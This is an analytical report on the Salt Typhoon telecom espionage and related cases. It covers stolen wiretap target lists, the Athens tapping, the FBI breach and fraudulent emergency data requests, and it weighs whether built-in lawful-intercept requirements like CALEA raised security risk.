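Published counts range from three companies to hundreds, and from about 150 people to almost every American. *‘Unrestrained’ Chinese cyberattackers may have stolen data from almost every American* (The New York Times, 2025) gives the highest count of people, and puts the number of countries targeted at more than 80. *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (Nextgov/FCW), a report on an official briefing in December 2024, gives the lowest count of people.

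| Reported | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | at least 3 | US carriers | Stars and Stripes |
| November 2024 | upward of 10 | telecoms companies | West Hawaii Today |
| Early December 2024 | about 80 | providers in the US and abroad | Nextgov/FCW |
| Early December 2024 | at least 8 | US carriers, by the White House's count | Tucker |
| 27 December 2024 | 9 | US carriers, by the White House's count | Tucker |
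| August 2026 | hundreds | companies of all kinds | SC Media |
| December 2024 | about 150 | people whose communications the hackers accessed | Nextgov/FCW |
| January 2025 | over 1 million | users whose call records they obtained | To Vima |
| September 2025 | nearly every American | people whose information they may have stolen | The New York Times |
| February 2026 | well over 1 million | Americans from whom they certainly stole information | Nextgov/FCW |

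Most of these figures are compatible because they count different things. The 80 providers include foreign ones, while the White House's nine do not. The hackers obtained the calls or texts of the 150 people and the call records of the million.

The counts also depend on how hard people looked. The White House added the ninth carrier after giving companies guidance on how to hunt for the hackers. Press counts also sometimes rose before the official count did, which may be why the Times reported more than ten companies a month before the White House reached nine.

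An FBI official said it was certain that Salt Typhoon affected "well over a million" Americans, so that figure is best read as a minimum. Officials think it possible that "nearly every American" was affected. So many logs are missing that there may never be a precise number.

### What is known about the wiretap systems

There is strong evidence that the hackers got into the wiretap systems. At the December 2024 briefing, a senior FBI official told reporters that the hackers had accessed the CALEA environment, the systems carriers run to meet their wiretap duty. To Vima names Verizon and AT&T as the carriers. According to investigators, the hackers had access for about six months at one company and about 18 at the other. If the longer period ended in October 2024 or soon after, it began around the spring of 2023.

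The evidence that the hackers copied secrets connected with wiretaps is nearly as good, though the official wording is vague. The joint statement of November 2024 doesn't mention a wiretap system, and its phrase "information that was subject to" court-ordered requests could mean a list of targets or the call data that carriers had gathered about them.

The Times reported that the hackers had obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring. The Journal reported that they had taken from Verizon and AT&T a list of people under court-ordered surveillance in recent months, including suspected Chinese agents. Both papers interviewed many officials, some of whom may have spoken to both. The hackers very likely stole a target list, but it is less likely that the list was complete. A list taken from two carriers would normally leave out other carriers' customers,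 so "nearly complete" might only mean nearly complete for those two.

An FBI official said that the hackers did not necessarily get in through the CALEA wiretap systems in every case. According to the FBI, forensic analysis indicated that, for two of the victims, the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system and the devices around it. People often say instead that the wiretap systems were how the hackers got in. EPIC (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, wrote that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA had required carriers to build.

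The FBI's version is better supported because it is based on forensic work, and EPIC cited none. But it covers only two victims, and the official's wording does not rule out that the hackers entered another carrier through its wiretap system.

At the same briefing, officials complained that earlier media reports had wrongly described the wiretap system as the hackers' focus. They called it "one of several targets", according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*. But the first reports by the Journal and the Post had been fairly careful about this, and both mentioned that the hackers had also reached more general internet traffic.

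Sources disagree most about whether the hackers used a wiretap system to listen to people the FBI was already tapping. The Times reported in November 2024 that officials did not believe this had happened. In January 2025 the Journal reported that investigators were unsure whether the hackers had managed to send live calls and texts from people under surveillance back to China. It seems safest to treat the question as unresolved, especially since the hackers deleted logs.

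The hackers could also have used the system to start new taps, as the intruders did in Athens. The clearest claim that they did something like this comes from Senator Ron Wyden, who said in July 2025 that they "even co-opted" the wiretap system and accessed politicians' phone calls (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025). Nextgov/FCW likewise wrote in February 2026 that the hackers had targeted top officials' communications by accessing lawful intercept systems. Wyden sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee and may know more than he can say publicly, but neither account explains how the tapping worked.

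Other evidence suggests that the hackers collected politicians' calls without using the wiretap systems, though no published forensic finding rules out their use. The FBI and CISA listed the theft of private communications separately from the copying of court-order information. The Journal's reporters also treated them as separate operations with different purposes, and wrote that the hackers had entered the wiretap systems to learn how much the FBI knew about Chinese spies. With control of routers, the hackers may not have needed the wiretap function to collect the calls.

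Several other things remain unknown:

- how the hackers got from the rest of the network into the wiretap systems, for example with a stolen password or through a software flaw;
- whether they were able to add numbers to the target list or delete them;
- whether they reached wiretap systems at any carrier besides Verizon and AT&T;
- which national security orders they saw, since the FBI official declined to say which of the relevant systems they had accessed.

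None of these gaps puts the first premise in doubt, because capture includes taking the secrets that a sanctioned access channel holds, and outsiders almost certainly did that at Verizon and AT&T. The US intruders were clearly outsiders, but it's uncertain whether they operated the wiretap function, as somebody definitely did in Greece. It's also uncertain whether the people responsible in Greece were outsiders.

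### Why a target list is valuable

A stolen list of tapped numbers may be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than eavesdropping. CALEA systems handle ordinary criminal wiretaps as well as orders under Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. The list is therefore likely to include the numbers of suspected spies.

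Suppose a Chinese intelligence officer runs ten agents in the United States, and three of their phone numbers are on the list. The officer can tell those three to stop work or leave the country, or can leave them in place and have them lie on the phone for the FBI to overhear. A former senior US intelligence official described both possibilities to the Post and called such information "a golden opportunity" for China to thwart American intelligence collection.

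The seven numbers missing from the list are useful too, because they suggest which agents the FBI hasn't noticed. Officials told the Times that the hack had almost certainly given China a "road map" to which of its spies the United States had identified and which it had missed. But an agent whose number was missing could still be under surveillance if the list covered only some carriers or if the FBI was watching the agent by other means. The hackers could probably also combine the numbers on the list with location data to work out who was under surveillance.

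Reading a list is probably also easier to hide than running taps, because much less can go wrong when someone copies a file and leaves. The Athens operation came to light because an update to its rogue software disrupted text messages.

Before Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hackers who breached Google in an attack disclosed in 2010 also reached a database of information about US surveillance targets.

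### The 2022 report that CISA withheld

In November 2026, Bloomberg's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, carried by Claims Journal, reported that the government had received a detailed warning about phone network security two years before Salt Typhoon became public. The warning came in a 111-page report commissioned by CISA and finished in June 2022. It concluded that US networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" and that attackers could readily compromise them from anywhere in the world.

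The report deals mainly with Signaling System 7 (SS7), a protocol that phone networks use to exchange routing information for calls and texts. CISA withheld the report from the public for four years. Kevin Briggs, a former senior CISA official who helped commission it, said his superiors had blocked its release because they feared damaging the agency's relationship with the telecoms industry. In court, CISA argued that the report contained privileged information. It also said it had not adopted the recommendations because the report made technical claims without the evidence needed to verify them.

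In 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill requiring publication of the report, and a CISA spokesperson said the agency "intends to release" it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report* (2025). Three months later the report was still secret. EPIC obtained a redacted copy through a lawsuit and published it on 19 November 2026.

CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, replied that the report contained nothing new and that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7. This reply answers only part of the report, which EPIC says also covers weaknesses in a second protocol, Diameter.

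The report apparently did not predict Salt Typhoon's method. One former US official told Bloomberg that the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but both that official and a second former official said the hackers had not used it to get into American networks. Repairing SS7 would therefore have made their preparations harder, but it wouldn't have secured the unpatched devices and poorly protected accounts through which they entered.

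Wyden argues more broadly that if CISA had published the report in 2022, Congress would have had time to prevent the hacks by imposing mandatory security standards on phone companies. This assumes that Congress would have acted quickly and that the standards would have covered the weaknesses the hackers used. According to the FBI's timeline, the intrusions were already under way by 2019, so standards adopted after the summer of 2022 would have come too late to prevent the first of them. Those standards might still have kept the hackers out of the wiretap systems, if the hackers first reached those systems in 2023.

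### What the FCC did

In December 2024, Neuberger said the Biden administration had concluded that voluntary measures had failed, and called for mandatory security practices. The FCC responded in January 2025 by ruling that CALEA's security duty covers carriers' whole networks.

Industry groups petitioned against the ruling in February 2025. EPIC opposed the petition, arguing that Congress had never meant CALEA to give carriers an excuse for negligent security. Wyden and Warner later asked the FCC to set mandatory minimum security standards for the whole sector. The commission withdrew the ruling in November 2025, about ten months after issuing it.

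Officials believed the hackers had left the wiretap systems by the time of the first decision, so neither decision could have affected the breaches. The withdrawal matters more for future attempts, because the FCC now reads CALEA as not requiring a carrier to secure its whole network, and at two of the victims the hackers were in other parts of the network before they reached the wiretap systems.

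## Ways a sanctioned channel can be captured, with other known cases

In Athens, intruders ran the wiretap function themselves. At Verizon and AT&T, the best-supported finding is that hackers copied a list of people under surveillance. Both count as capture, but they are quite different events, and someone can also capture a sanctioned access channel without hacking anything. It helps to separate five kinds of capture:

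- An intruder operates the function, choosing whom to tap and receiving the copied calls. Athens is the clearest case.
- An intruder reads the target list, or other records of how the channel is being used. Salt Typhoon is the clearest case.
- An intruder gets in through a supplier or another intermediary that the channel's operator trusts. The clearest case is an intrusion that the FBI found in its own network in February 2026.
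- Somebody impersonates an authorised requester, and the operator hands over data in the belief that the request is genuine. Criminals do this by sending fake emergency requests from stolen government email accounts.
- An authorised holder misuses the channel. A Brooklyn prosecutor did this when she forged court orders to tap two people she knew.

These categories overlap because some describe what a person can do with a captured channel (operate the function or read the list) and others describe how they get access to it (through a supplier, by impersonation or through misuse). The FBI intrusion fits two of them, because the intruders came in through a third party and reached data about surveillance targets.

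### The FBI breach of February 2026

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries from one of its internal systems. A notice to Congress, which the Associated Press (2026) obtained, described the system as unclassified but sensitive. It held personal information about people the FBI was investigating, along with the results of pen register and trap-and-trace surveillance. A pen register logs the numbers a phone dials and a trap-and-trace device logs the numbers that call it, but neither records what anyone says.

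CALEA requires carriers to be able to supply this kind of call data, so the system was at the receiving end of the wiretap channel. Salt Typhoon had taken its list from the carriers, at the sending end. Even if a carrier secured its own equipment perfectly, the same secrets could still leak from the agency that receives them.

The breach probably exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* attributes this to two unnamed people, one of whom was familiar with a later notice to Congress. Bloomberg's reporters read that notice and found that it did not specify which data the intruders might have compromised, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The claim therefore rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has published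 how many numbers may have been exposed.

A phone number doesn't always identify its owner, but an intelligence service would recognise its own agents' numbers and could use the call data to see which of those agents' contacts the FBI also knew about.

The FBI said the intruders got in through a third party. According to the first notice to Congress, they used the infrastructure of "a commercial Internet Service Provider vendor" to exploit the FBI's network security controls. The phrase could mean an internet provider that sells services to the FBI, or a company that supplies such a provider. No public account explains how the intruders got from there into the surveillance system.

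Fox News (2026) was told that the affected systems were in the Virgin Islands, not at FBI headquarters. Some specialist outlets have identified the system as DCS-3000, part of the FBI's network for collecting surveillance data, but IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* notes that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed this.

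The FBI told Congress on 4 March that it was investigating suspicious activity, according to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a 'Major Incident'* (2026). In early March the White House called a meeting about the breach with the FBI, the NSA and CISA. On 23 March senior Justice Department officials concluded that the breach was a "major incident" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014.

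That label applies to a breach that is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or other US interests, or that exposes a significant amount of personal information. The finding therefore shows that officials took the breach seriously, but it doesn't by itself show that foreign spies learned whom the FBI was watching. The Justice Department also set up a working group on cyber resilience, and the FBI opened a criminal investigation.

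#### Who did it

China is the main suspect. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese link, and Fox News was told that China was responsible. An unnamed US official told Politico it was "embarrassing" that the adversary the bureau is supposed to track had compromised it. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, also described the breach as China's work.

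But the notices to Congress named no culprit, and Nextgov/FCW said it had not independently confirmed a definitive link to China. The FBI statement it quoted did not name a country either. Several news organisations pointed to the same country, which is decent evidence, but it is weaker if they relied on the same few officials.

Two later announcements are easy to confuse with this breach. In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI seized internet domains used by a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY. The FBI said the group had breached the Justice Department, NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and other institutions (Kelly, 2026, *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA*). The FBI is part of the Justice Department, so the February breach could in principle be one of these. But the government did not describe the scope or nature of the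 breaches, and the announcement, as Kelly reports it, does not link QTFY to the surveillance system.

The December 2026 news concerns a different FBI system. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some officials and experts think hackers linked to China probably used an AI hacking tool called Artex to get into the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's shared database of criminal justice records. A Chinese engineer released Artex as a defensive tool in the summer of 2026, and hackers then adapted it. The February intrusion came months before that release, so it can't have involved the public version of Artex.

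### The surveillance database at Google

In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers in China had broken into its network. It did not mention that they had reached a database of information about US surveillance targets. That became public in May 2013, when current and former officials told the Washington Post.

The database held several years of information about surveillance, including court orders covering Gmail accounts. The Japan Times' *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013) reports that the hackers apparently wanted to find out which Chinese intelligence operatives in the United States were under surveillance. China could have learned from an order for a Gmail account that American investigators suspected its user.

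It's unclear how much the hackers learned. The later accounts, such as Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack*, repeat the Post's story and so don't confirm it independently. A report from Microsoft gives the story some support. According to Hot Air's *Chinese breach of Google in 2010 exposed counter-espionage data* (2013), Microsoft reported attempts on its own systems at about the same time, and the hackers there also went after accounts that US investigators were watching. That would be quite a coincidence if they had been after email in general.

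Google then argued for months with the FBI and the Justice Department over whether the FBI could see technical logs and other information about the breach. Google held the evidence, even though the exposed orders could do the most harm to the government. A similar problem hampered the Greek investigation, where police depended largely on material from Vodafone.

People sometimes make the stronger claim that the hackers got into Gmail accounts through the system Google had built to comply with search warrants. The security expert Bruce Schneier stated this as fact in an essay but called it a "rumor" in *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google* (Schneier, 2010). If the claim were true, the hackers would have operated the access function as well as read its records. The 2013 reports support only the reading of records, so it seems best to count Google as a second case of a stolen target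 list and leave the stronger claim open.

### Fraudulent emergency data requests

Suppose a kidnapper is using an online account and police need to know whose it is within the hour. They can send the company an emergency data request, which bypasses some of the usual review. The company has to decide quickly whether the request is real, and a government email address is one of the main pieces of evidence it has.

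The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to companies dated 4 November, describes how criminals gain access to the email accounts of officials in the United States and elsewhere and use them to send fraudulent emergency requests for customer data. The company's own staff then look up the customer and send the data, so the criminals don't need to break into its systems. The extortion group Lapsus$ had used the same method earlier, and the FBI said it had become more common as criminals sold stolen accounts and shared instructions.

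The notice gives several examples:

- In August 2023 a criminal was offering lessons, for $100, in how to write and submit these requests for information on any social media account.
- In October 2023 another wrote that a government email address let its user "become" a law enforcement officer.
- In December 2023 criminals sent a fake request claiming that somebody would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered at once.
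- In March 2024 a criminal claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries.
- Also in March 2024, a criminal posted photos of a fraudulent request to PayPal. It cited a child trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code.
- In August 2024 a seller offered American government email accounts, guidance on emergency requests and genuine stolen subpoenas.

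These examples are weaker evidence than they appear. Most are claims that criminals made on forums, often while trying to sell something. PayPal is the only company the notice names as a recipient, and it refused the request. The notice also gives no count of successful requests. But the FBI says the practice exposes people's personal information, and buyers would presumably lose interest in a method that never worked.

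A successful request gets the criminal something like a customer's username, email address and phone number. This is far less than a live wiretap provides, but it can be enough to harass the customer or write them a convincing fraudulent message.

The FBI advises companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check whether the legal references fit the supposed sender. A foreign police force would not attach an American subpoena. These checks would catch a careless forger, but probably not one who had bought a real subpoena to copy. The FBI also suggests contacting both the sender and the authority behind the request. Contacting the authority is better, since a reply to a stolen email account may go to the criminal.

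A company that phones the requesting police force before answering each emergency request will stop more impostors, but the delay will sometimes make it too late to help a real victim. Any channel meant for emergencies has this problem to some extent.

### A prosecutor who forged wiretap orders

Tara Lenich was a senior prosecutor in the Brooklyn district attorney's office, where her work included wiretap investigations. For more than a year, in 2015 and 2016, she illegally tapped the phones of a police detective and a fellow prosecutor for personal reasons. She forged judges' signatures on wiretap orders and used her office's equipment to listen to the calls. She pleaded guilty in federal court in 2017, and the following year a judge sentenced her to a year and a day in prison.

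CALEA requires a carrier employee to personally activate a tap, but this offers little protection against a forged court order. The order appears to come from a judge, and the office that sent it regularly sends real ones. The employee would have to call the court to discover the forgery.

Lenich's case is best described as misuse by an authorised holder, although it involved some impersonation because she pretended that judges had approved the taps. Her job had already given her access to the wiretap equipment and the trust of the people around her, whereas the criminals in the FBI's notice first have to steal an official identity.

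### Testing the definition on hard cases

A channel is captured when someone not entitled to it uses it, or when anyone uses it for an unauthorised purpose. Several real cases are hard to classify under this definition.

**Intruders can find the channel after breaking in elsewhere.** At two of Salt Typhoon's victims, the hackers were in other parts of the network before they moved to the wiretap system. This still counts as capture, because the definition concerns what people do with the channel, wherever they entered the network. Similarly, a burglar who climbs through a caretaker's window and finds keys to every flat in the building can do much more damage, even though the keys didn't let him in.

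The route does matter for a different question, which is whether the channel made the break-in more likely.

Hackers who copy a politician's calls through a compromised router, without touching the wiretap system, have intercepted the calls illegally but haven't captured a wiretap channel in the sense used here. Nobody has explained how Salt Typhoon collected politicians' calls, so it is unclear whether the group captured a wiretap channel to do it.

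**Intruders who reach the channel but may not have used it.** Suppose all we know is that a hacker was logged into a wiretap system for ten minutes. This is access without proven capture. For a target list, though, the two are almost the same, because reading the list is already using it, and a hacker can remember a phone number without copying a file.

**Data that has already reached the agency.** The FBI system breached in February 2026 held results that existed only because carriers had supplied call data under legal orders. Those results can show whom the FBI is watching, so they are secrets of the access channel even though they were stored in a police database. A breach of the National Crime Information Center doesn't count, because its records, such as arrest warrants, would exist even if nobody had ever built a wiretap system.

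**Requests that fail.** PayPal refused the fraudulent request it received, so the case doesn't count as a capture, but it is evidence that people attempt them.

**Access that a government tolerated.** According to an unnamed former US official, the Greek government secretly approved the Athens tapping for the Olympics, and the NSA later used it to spy on senior Greek officials. If that's true, the later tapping was capture, because the Greek government had not approved that purpose.

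The earlier tapping is harder to classify because it depends on what "authorised" means. If it means that somebody in charge agreed, the tapping during the Olympics was authorised, and capture began only when the targets changed. If it means that the law allowed it, a minister's secret approval isn't enough, and the tapping was probably capture from the start. Greece did not yet have a procedure in force for using the function, and no one has produced a legal order for these taps.

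The legal meaning is better. Under the other, a head of government could never capture a wiretap system, because anything she ordered would count as authorised, even tapping the opposition leader's phone without a warrant. This matters for an override channel in an AI agent because the case for law-following AI is largely about officials who give illegal orders.

A legal definition of capture, however, excludes some harmful uses. A government with a large majority can pass a law that lets it tap its critics, and the tapping then no longer counts as capture, though it harms them just as much. So a low number of captures would not show that people use a channel well.

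### Differences in harm and detection

The kinds of capture do different damage and leave different evidence behind.

| Kind of capture | What the captor gets | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder operates the function | live calls of any customer | faults in altered software; running taps that match no approved order |
| An intruder reads the target list | knowledge of who is under surveillance | unusual logins or transfers, if the logs survive |
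| An intruder enters through a supplier | whatever the supplier's connection can reach | odd activity on a connection that staff normally trust |
| Someone impersonates a requester | records of the customers named in the request | a call to the agency that supposedly sent it |
| An authorised holder misuses the channel | whatever the holder's job allows | a comparison with the court's own records; a suspicious colleague |

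Operating the function could harm the public the most, because it can expose anyone's private conversations for as long as the tap runs. It also gives whoever runs the tap more chances to make a mistake, such as the faulty update in Athens.

A stolen target list mainly hurts the investigators and anyone whose safety depends on their secrecy. The damage is also harder to repair. Vodafone could stop the illegal taps by deleting the software, and a company can replace stolen passwords, but the FBI can't make a stolen target list secret again. It has to assume that the other side knows about every exposed investigation, even if the intruder had access for only an afternoon.

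Detecting a stolen list tends to depend on somebody noticing the intrusion. Microsoft's researchers noticed odd data on Salt Typhoon's sites, and the FBI noticed abnormal logs in February 2026. If those intruders had hidden their traces a little better, there might have been nothing to notice, because the wiretaps kept working normally.

The harm an attacker can do by entering through a supplier depends on where the supplier's connection leads. This kind of entry is hard to detect because the traffic comes from a company that is supposed to be connected. If the supplier serves many customers, a single break-in could give the attacker access to several of them.

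A fake request usually does less damage than a hacked wiretap system, but an impostor can easily send more of them. Hacking into a wiretap system may take months of skilled work, while the FBI's notice describes a criminal charging $100 to teach people how to send fake requests. The company's security team may see no sign of an attack, because no one has broken into its systems and the employee who sends the data is doing their job.

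Misuse by an authorised holder is hard to spot for much the same reason. In Athens, an auditor with a complete list of approved taps could have compared it with the taps that were running and found about a hundred extra ones. The same audit would have missed Lenich's taps, because each had a forged order on file. To find them, the auditor would have had to ask the judges whether they had signed the orders.

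## Whether the wiretap requirement raised the risk

Intruders captured wiretap channels in Greece and the United States, but they might have done as much damage to phone networks with no wiretap function. Whether the channels made anyone less safe depends on their marginal risk, which is the extra harm expected because they exist.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hackers have a 30% chance of breaking into a carrier's network, whether or not it contains a wiretap system. If they get in, their chance of doing the worst kind of harm, such as finding out whom the FBI is tapping, is 50% with a wiretap system and 10% without one.

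- With the channel, the chance of the worst harm is 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%.
- Without it, the chance is 0.30 × 0.10 = 3%.

The channel therefore adds 12 percentage points. This result depends heavily on the 10%, which is the hardest number to know. If hackers could do the same harm without a wiretap system 45% of the time instead of 10%, the channel would add only 1.5 points. The channel could also make a break-in more likely, by giving hackers another way in or another reason to try. If it raised the chance of a break-in from 30% to 40%, it would add 17 points.

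Whether the requirement raised the risk also depends on what police would do without the channel. They used to tap a phone by attaching clips to the suspect's line at the local exchange. The computer scientist Susan Landau explains in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (2024) that this stopped working with the digital switches and mobile phones of the 1990s. Without CALEA, police would probably have lost some taps. Some carriers might have built the function voluntarily, but probably not many, because phone companies had helped defeat an FBI proposal in 1992 and CALEA came with $500 million to help them convert old switches.

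Without the requirement, police would probably also have hacked more phones and computers directly. Landau testified at the House Judiciary Committee's *Foreign Influence on American's Data Through the CLOUD Act* (2025) hearing that when Apple refused to help unlock a terrorist's iPhone in 2016, a consultant for the FBI got in anyway. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein said on a Lawfare podcast that such lawful hacking had proved more robust than he first thought. It has risks, since police need flaws that nobody has fixed, but it doesn't require every carrier to keep a wiretap system.

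### The case that CALEA made the breaches worse

Landau gives four ways in which CALEA may have made it easier to hack wiretap systems:

- The regulations let carriers deliver tapped calls and call data to police over the internet. The original specification called for leased lines, which are much easier to secure.
- Automation has largely removed people from the process. Hacking a computer is easier than finding a phone company employee to corrupt.
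- Carriers store wiretap orders more centrally. An order for a landline was a local matter. A mobile carrier's main subscriber database covers hundreds of thousands of customers and includes whether each is under a warrant, so that a tap can follow a customer who roams onto another network.
- Intermediary firms now sit between carriers and the many agencies that order taps. Several carriers seemed to have been hacked, so Landau thought it possible that the hackers had started with one of these firms.

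Landau presents this account as inference. In a November 2024 article, she wrote that CALEA "appears" to have made the hacking easier, and stressed the word because no technical details were public. Elsewhere in the article, she wrote that the breach "almost certainly occurred as a result of" CALEA. About three weeks later, the FBI said that at two victims the hackers had been in other parts of the network first. In her June 2025 testimony, Landau made only the narrower, more defensible claim that CALEA appeared to have made the databases of wiretap targets easier to reach.

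Her four points vary in strength. No one has confirmed that the hackers reached the carriers through an intermediary. Her point about automation needs qualifying, because CALEA still requires a carrier employee to activate each tap. But that employee may do little more than click a button, and a hacker can read the target list without activating a tap. Centralisation results partly from mobile phones themselves. Customers can call from anywhere, so any carrier that taps mobile phones needs to be able to recognise the target across its whole network, with or without CALEA.

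Landau and two other computer scientists, Steven Bellovin and Matt Blaze, had made a more general argument when the FCC extended CALEA to internet telephony. Companies don't depend on wiretap software for their normal business, so they are unlikely to pay for a very secure version. Few friendly people examine the code. The criminals and spies whom police want to tap have the strongest reason to look for holes, and they will keep quiet about what they find. Athens fits this argument quite well, since Vodafone's exchanges contained a wiretap function that the company had no use for.

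Blaze returned to the subject in April 2025, when he testified at the House Oversight Committee's *Salt Typhoon* (2025) hearing. Schneier (2025), in *Arguing Against CALEA*, quotes the main point of his written testimony, that CALEA's requirements have changed little in three decades while the networks that have to meet them have changed radically. The attack surface, meaning the places where an intruder could try to get in, has therefore grown. According to The Washington Times (2025), Blaze told the committee that engineers now program and manage switches remotely, often over the internet. Like Landau, he mentioned internet delivery, intermediaries and the loss of the human in the loop.

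This argument partly supports the other side. Blaze says that compromising a phone network is now little different from any other computer intrusion, which suggests that hackers would get into a network whether or not it had a wiretap system. But weak networks and wiretap systems each make the other more dangerous. Suppose that in the example above the chance of a break-in doubles to 60% because carriers have connected their switches to the internet. The channel then adds 24 percentage points instead of 12, even though the channel itself is the same. A wiretap requirement that was fairly safe in 1994 could likewise have become dangerous without any change to the law.

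Blaze also called wiretap interfaces in every switch "effectively an open invitation to foreign adversaries" (quoted in Muffett 2025, *Matt Blaze*). There is little evidence from Salt Typhoon that the interfaces attract hackers who would otherwise have left the carriers alone, if that is what he means. Phone networks are valuable targets for spies anyway, and the FBI said that the group's aims went far beyond the wiretap systems.

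### The case that weak networks were to blame

The opposing case comes mostly from officials, who have said the hackers relied mainly on poor security across the telecoms industry, according to CyberScoop. Senator Maria Cantwell listed weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and flaws that had been public for years. All of these would be just as dangerous in a network with no wiretap system.

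Much of what the hackers took also had little to do with wiretapping. An FBI official said they had gained unprecedented access to records of whom Americans communicate with, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI's cyber division called the collection of these records "gigantic and seemingly indiscriminate" (CyberScoop, 2025). Carriers need call records to bill their customers, so the records would have existed even if Congress had never passed CALEA.

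Hackers could also listen to calls without a built-in wiretap function. In 1987, seven years before CALEA, the Californian hacker Kevin Poulsen allegedly eavesdropped on security staff at the phone company Pacific Bell while they were trying to stop him. In the 1990s a group called the Phonemasters got into the networks of AT&T, MCI, Sprint and others. At various times they could eavesdrop on calls and redirect them, according to court records described in TELECOM Digest. Phone company staff need access to test lines and reroute calls, and an intruder who gains that access can misuse it.

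Other incidents show how exposed the networks were in general. Landau describes a teenager who broke into a phone switch in central Massachusetts over the internet in 1997. The switch didn't check who was connecting to it. He corrupted its data and cut off communications at Worcester's airport, which had to close for six hours.

These facts are strong evidence that weak security let Salt Typhoon in, but they show much less about what the wiretap systems added once the hackers were inside. Weak security and the wiretap systems could both have contributed, and some people point to both. Cantwell, who listed the basic weaknesses, also said that the hackers had exploited the wiretap system (Cantwell (2025), in *Senator Cantwell Opening Statement and Q&A*). An article in War on the Rocks blames basic failures such as old equipment and weak passwords, but also recommends that carriers lock down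 their lawful intercept systems.

### Kevin Poulsen and the wiretap records of 1989

Lists of wiretap targets existed before CALEA, and people were already trying to steal them. In the mid-1980s Poulsen had a security clearance and a job at SRI International, a research institute that did military work. Prosecutors said that he was also breaking into Pacific Bell's buildings and computers. According to the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, he used the company's computers on 17 August 1989 to discover federal wiretaps on a restaurant in Malibu and on Ronald Lorenzo, a reputed member of the Bonanno crime family. The Los Angeles Times' *The Last Hacker* (1993) gives a detailed account.

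The indictment also accused him of stealing a printout of phone numbers belonging to Ferdinand Marcos, the exiled Philippine president, and several associates. The FBI was using the numbers in an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Ace Indicted in Tapping of U.S. Network*.

These are allegations by prosecutors, who withdrew a charge that Poulsen had compromised an FBI wiretap on Marcos and, as part of a plea agreement, dropped an espionage charge. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud and other offences, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Espionage Charge Dropped as Part of Hacker's Plea Agreement*. But Landau, who has every reason to emphasise what CALEA changed, accepts that Poulsen gained access to Pacific Bell's wiretap databases.

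She also explains that in the 1980s each tap needed its own phone line to the police, so the phone company kept a database of all the taps at its "work centers", of which each city had a few. CALEA therefore did not create the target list.

Landau replies that automation since Poulsen's time has made it easier to get at a larger pool of wiretap orders. The comparison with Salt Typhoon supports her. Poulsen allegedly made more than 40 intrusions into Pacific Bell facilities while he worked for SRI, and stole manuals and passwords to help him get into the computers, but Pacific Bell was only one regional company. Salt Typhoon apparently took a list of recent targets from two national carriers.

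A burglar also risks being caught in ways that a hacker in China does not. Police discovered Poulsen's activities in 1988 because he was late with the rent on a storage locker, where they found lock picks and a photograph of him picking the lock of a phone company trailer.

It's less clear how much of this change in scale CALEA caused. Even without the law, a large carrier that tapped phones for the police in 2024 would probably have kept its list of taps on a networked computer. But CALEA required carriers to be able to tap phones, including many carriers that might otherwise have had no taps to list.

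### Athens without RES

CALEA had no legal force in Greece, so the Athens case is evidence about building in a wiretap function, not about the American law. The law may still have contributed indirectly. Landau says that the wiretap interface in the Greek exchanges followed European specifications modelled on CALEA's requirements. Computer security expert Nicholas Weaver, quoted in Reason (2024), notes that any phone switch sold in the United States must have wiretapping built in. A manufacturer that sells the same exchange in many countries has little reason to remove the function for one of them.

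Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Vodafone would have had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the extra hardware, software and passwords needed to activate the wiretap function. The intruders used their own software instead.

RES, the wiretap software already in the exchanges, did the central job of copying the calls. Without it, the intruders would have had to write code to:

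- detect when a tapped phone started or received a call;
- duplicate the speech in both directions without disturbing the conversation;
- connect the copy to a shadow phone and disconnect it when the call ended.

The intruders might have found a short cut in conference calling, which Prevelakis and Spinellis mention among the features that manufacturers have added to phone exchanges. A conference call already joins a third phone to a conversation, so the intruders could perhaps have adapted it to add a silent listener. They would then have had to hide the listener from the callers and the billing system.

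The intruders' rogue software was skillfully written, so they could probably have managed one or the other. But extra code would have taken longer to write and given them more chances to make a mistake, and a faulty update did eventually expose them. They might also have struggled to fit it in, because the areas Ericsson reserved for patches were small.

Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues cite Athens as an example of built-in wiretapping making tapping easier for everyone, not just the police. It does seem to have made tapping easier in Athens, but the case doesn't show that the tapping would have been impossible without it. In terms of the earlier example, the chance of the worst harm without the channel was probably well above 10% for intruders this skilled.

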